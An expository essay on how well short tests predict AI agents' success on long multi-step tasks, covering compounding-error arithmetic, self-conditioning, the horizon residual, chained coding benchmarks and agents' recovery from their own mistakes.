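Suppose an agent enters 100 invoices in a ledger, and a single wrong entry makes the whole ledger incorrect. If the agent gets 99 percent of entries right, it will produce a correct ledger about 37 percent of the time. This estimate, the product forecast, uses the same formula as the chance of succeeding in eight attempts out of eight, except that the attempts are steps in one job.

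### A small error in p becomes a large error in the forecast

If the 99 percent comes from 1,000 trials, its 95 percent interval runs from about 98.4 to 99.6 percent. Over 100 steps, the lower figure gives a forecast success rate of about 20 percent and the upper one about 68 percent, so the tester still doesn't know whether the agent will succeed more often than it fails.

For small errors, the relative error in the forecast is about n times the relative error in p. If p is 0.1 percent too high, a forecast for 100 steps will be about 10 percent too high, and a forecast for 1,000 steps will be 2.7 times the correct value.

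Narrowing the forecast for 100 steps to between 33 and 40 percent would take about 39,000 one-step trials. The tester could get the same precision by running the whole task about 670 times and counting the successes. If the tester can spot each error at once and stop the run, those runs would take about 42,000 steps in total. The short trials therefore save hardly any work in this example, though they are easier to run in parallel. The full runs give the right answer even if the steps aren't independent.

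Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to make a more optimistic point. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 98 percent accurate on each step has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99 percent accuracy the number rises to 69, at 99.5 percent to 138, and at 99.9 percent to 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the run. Scores on short tests could therefore improve by less and less each year while the length of task an agent can complete keeps doubling.

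Long runs are hard to forecast from short tests because two models may have almost the same score even though one can work several times longer than the other. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up a list of numbers and add them in a single reply, to find the longest list each could handle with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made one about every 9,800 steps, Claude every 1,900 and Gemini every 540. In a test of 1,000 single steps, Gemini would probably make one or two errors and the other two models none.

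### Whether steps get harder as a run goes on

The product forecast assumes that p stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues first tested two openly downloadable families of models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, even though they scored each addition separately,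 so an earlier mistake in the total didn't count against later turns.

The conversation might have become too long, or the model's own mistakes might have led it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length itself lowered accuracy, though less in larger models. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, were almost perfect. But accuracy fell in all of these models as the share of errors in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums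 is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors didn't lower their accuracy. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents mostly reason before they act, so the experiment is weak evidence that today's agents have the same problem. But it shows that a model's accuracy on the first step can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the hundredth, even when the steps are equally hard.

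### The horizon residual

A low success rate on long tasks doesn't by itself show that an agent gets worse as it works. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose comparing the observed success rate with a forecast from the separate stages. For each stage, a tester starts the agent from a checkpoint at which the earlier stages are already complete, and measures how often it passes. Multiplying these rates gives the forecast. The horizon residual is then

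horizon residual = ln(forecast success / observed success)

Suppose an agent has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds 80 percent of the time on each one when tested separately. The forecast for completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If the agent completes all four in only 10 percent of runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the forecast was about four times the actual rate. A residual of zero would mean the forecast was right, and a negative residual would mean the agent did better than predicted.

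On the logarithmic scale, about a third of the fall from 80 to 10 percent comes from having four chances to fail instead of one. The residual is the other two-thirds.

The residual doesn't show what went wrong. The agent's first edits may have damaged the program, or a long record of commands and error messages may have distracted it. It may have lost track of the goal or failed to check its work. Or the separate tests may have been too easy, because a checkpoint can reveal where the next fault is, and an agent that starts each repair afresh may get more time in total than one that does all four in a row. The residual would then be positive even if the agent worked just as well at the end of a run as at the start.

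Each stage's share of the residual comes from comparing the agent's success on that stage when it starts from a checkpoint with its success in runs that have gone well so far. In Peng and colleagues' example, the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third contributes 0.6 because the agent succeeds on it 80 percent of the time from a checkpoint and 44 percent of the time in those runs. The first repair could still be the cause, if the agent made that repair in a way that passed the tests but made the third one harder.

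Finding the cause requires further experiments that change one thing at a time. A tester could clear the conversation before the third repair and keep the agent's code, or keep the conversation and replace the code with a correct version. If only the second change helps, the code is the more likely cause.

Estimating the residual precisely also requires many long runs. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, the 95 percent interval around 1.41 would be about 0.5 to 2.3, so the forecast could be anywhere from less than twice to nearly ten times the true success rate. Most of this uncertainty arises because only about five of the full runs would succeed.

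### Coding agents that inherit their own changes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, and the fixes within a chain involve overlapping parts of the code. Jin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three ways of managing the conversation. They also compared two conditions, in which the agent started each bug either from a clean state with the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs or from code with the changes it had made itself.

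Agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs from a clean state and 36.5 percent when they inherited their own changes. The results by position suggest that the residual is not large, despite this gap. The table shows those results, averaged over the seven models, for the 97 chains of three bugs.

| | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed from a clean state | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Product of the clean-state rates so far | 55% | 35% | 23% |
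| Fixed with the agent's own earlier changes | 56% | 35% | 22% |

The middle row shows the success rates we would expect if an agent could fix a bug only after fixing all the earlier ones, and then fixed it as often as it does from a clean state. These rates match the observed ones almost exactly. The match is looser for individual models, but the difference is never more than about six percentage points. Ordinary compounding could therefore account for nearly all of the decline along the chain.

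The rates for whole chains support the same conclusion. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0 percent of chains when they started each bug from a clean state, and in 17.0 percent when they inherited their own earlier changes. The 20.0 percent can serve as a forecast for whole chains because attempts from a clean state don't affect each other, although Peng and colleagues classify ChainSWE as having no such forecast. The residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or only 0.16. Agents did worse than the forecast in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and setup, so there is probably a small real shortfall, although all 21 used the same 100 chains.

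Counting how often an agent completes a whole run is safer than multiplying its average success rates. Suppose an agent fixes 95 percent of bugs in easy programs and 45 percent in hard ones, and half of the programs are easy. Its average is 70 percent, so multiplying gives a forecast of 24 percent for fixing four bugs in a row in the same program. But the agent would fix all four in 81 percent of easy programs and 4 percent of hard ones, or about 43 percent overall. A tester who relied on the forecast would see the agent beat it and wrongly conclude that the agent was recovering from its mistakes.

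Agents fix far fewer bugs when they inherit their own changes, yet complete nearly as many chains, mainly because one failed fix usually makes the later ones fail too. The published rates imply that after failing an earlier bug, agents fixed the third at most about one time in ten. These later failures lower the number of bugs fixed but not the number of chains completed, since those chains had already failed.

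In one chain from MONAI, a medical imaging project, the developers had fixed an early bug by changing five files, but the agent changed only the two listed in the bug report. A later test then failed, although the agent had edited the right file for the later bug. When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to a single shared file, the agent had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. They admit that some of these failures may be unfair, because a later test can depend on details that were not in any earlier bug report.

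A company that needs every bug fixed could thus have forecast its success fairly well from the clean-state tests. A company that pays for each bug fixed would have expected agents to fix 58.9 percent of bugs, but they fixed 36.5 percent. Cubing the 36.5 percent to forecast success on three-bug chains would be just as wrong, because it predicts that agents will complete about 5 percent of them, and they completed 17 percent.

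Models that fixed more bugs from a clean state also tended to complete more whole chains. In the simplest setup, the rank correlation between the two was about .92, though this covers only seven models and the same bugs appear in both measures.

However, a run of three bugs is short. If the residual of 0.16 grew in proportion to the number of bugs, it would reach 1.6 over 30 bugs, and agents would complete a fifth as many chains as forecast.

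Jin and colleagues also compared agents that kept the conversation from earlier bugs with agents that started a new one. The two groups fixed almost the same share of bugs on average (36.9 and 36.5 percent), though GPT-5.5 did better with the old conversation. This is indirect evidence that seeing their own past mistakes does little harm to newer models' performance, although useful information in the conversation might have offset some harm. The faulty code the agents inherited seems to have mattered much more.

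*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer sequences. It divided the real history of seven software projects into 98 milestones, an average of 14 per project, each a substantial piece of work such as a new feature. Agents scored above 80 percent when they started each milestone from the project's real code. When they had to build on their own work, the best score was 38.03 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent.

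These scores aren't success rates, so they don't yet test the product forecast. Each combines the share of new functions the agent got working with a measure of how little it broke. An agent could score 50 percent on every milestone without completing any, and no agent fully completed more than 13.37 percent of them. The overall score is also an average across milestones, while the product forecast is for completing them all. Since a milestone may depend on several earlier ones or on none, a tester would have to account for those dependencies when combining the results.

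Compounding could produce even a fall this large. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing each of 14 milestones, but failing one causes it to miss all the later ones. On average, it would complete 27 percent of the milestones. If failures didn't affect later milestones, it would complete 80 percent. The best observed score lies between these two figures, though the comparison is rough because it treats scores as success rates.

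Deng and colleagues found that agents could still write code, adding new functions at a fairly steady pace throughout a project, but they broke more and more of what already worked. If an agent never repairs an early fault, that fault may also lower its score on every later milestone, so part of the decline in scores could come from counting a few old faults many times.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) tests agents on 12 chains of software package upgrades and reports an average success rate of 44.8 percent. But Peng and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't combine results from single upgrades into a forecast for a chain, so that figure can't show whether agents did worse than compounding their single-upgrade success rates would predict.

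### Longer versions of the same task

Real long tasks often contain harder steps than short ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by extending existing tasks, either inserting extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

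Success fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply in every setting. The drop came after very few extensions on websites, and after more extensions with operating systems and databases. Once success rates were low, the two models differed little except in the robot simulation.

A constant success rate per stage wouldn't produce that pattern. At 90 percent per stage, multiplying the rates gives a forecast of 90, 81, 73 and 66 percent for one to four stages, so each added stage lowers the forecast by less than the one before. A slow decline followed by a sharp drop suggests that the added stages were harder, that the agents reached some limit on memory or steps, or that earlier work made later work harder. Wang and colleagues would need matching tests of the separate stages to find out which.

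A language model classified what went wrong in more than 3,000 failures. Planning mistakes and forgotten instructions were common. The classifications agreed well with one person's on a sample of 40 failed runs, but they don't establish what caused the failures. An agent may forget an instruction in a run that had already failed for another reason.

### When agents repair their mistakes

The strongest reason to expect better results than the product forecast is that agents can notice errors and fix them. A program fails its tests, so the agent changes it and runs them again. If the agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the forecast becomes

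chance that the whole run succeeds = (p + (1 − p)c)^n

An agent that is 99 percent accurate on each step has a 37 percent chance of succeeding on a 100-step task if it repairs none of its errors. The chance rises to 61 percent if it repairs half of them and 90 percent if it repairs nine in ten. The horizon residuals in those two cases would be about −0.5 and −0.9. A forecast that ignores repairs is much too low for an agent that is good at finding its own mistakes.

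Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found signs of such recovery in agents searching the web for answers to difficult questions. They had five openly downloadable models rate their own confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to each word. They checked how well these signals separated runs that would fail from those that would succeed.

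Halfway through a run, none of the signals had an average AUROC above .60, where guessing would score .50. At the end, stated confidence had an AUROC of .85. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents announced a change of approach in 86.8 percent of runs, and did so an average of 8.5 times per run.

For example, one question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize, and then combined the two clues. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over these searches, but the last one led it to the right man, and its final confidence was 95. A tester who stopped the run when confidence was lowest would have missed the correct answer.

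The weak link between early confidence and success doesn't prove that agents were repairing mistakes, because their confidence may just have been a poor measure of how the search was going. Halfway through, the agents were 77 percent confident on average, but only 31 percent of runs succeeded. Someone reading the search results might have spotted the failing runs earlier. Still, confidence was more closely linked to success after the last change of approach, which supports the explanation that early confidence was often about a search the agent later abandoned.

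In coding tasks, confidence halfway through a run was more informative, with an AUROC between .66 and .78 for the three models tested. Agents also changed approach less often. A failed web search leaves nothing to undo, while a bad edit stays in the program until someone reverses it. A cashier's good days can offset her bad ones in a monthly total, but an agent can recover from an early mistake only if it can still reverse it.

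Checking for mistakes also has drawbacks. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total on every turn, Gemma3 did better at first, but its accuracy collapsed once the extra text used up the space available for the conversation. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Restarting a run may work better than pausing to reflect during it. Li, Yu and colleagues compared agents that paused to reconsider whenever their confidence fell with agents that finished the run and restarted if they weren't confident in the answer. For about the same number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers. If an agent succeeds on 37 percent of runs, and always recognises a failure and restarts, it will succeed within three attempts about 75 percent of the time. Real agents don't recognise every failure. A final confidence below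 80 was a reliable sign of failure, but fewer than half of the failed runs ended with confidence that low.

Whether repairs make a long run beat the forecast also depends on whether the short tests allowed retries. If they did, the agent's success rate on each test already includes those repairs, and only repairs to earlier stages can raise the result further. Agents in ChainSWE had up to 100 turns per bug in both conditions, but they seldom recovered once an earlier fix had failed, and the forecast was slightly too optimistic. It would more likely be too pessimistic for web research, where an agent that abandons a bad idea loses only time, but Peng and colleagues found no study that had made all the measurements needed to check.
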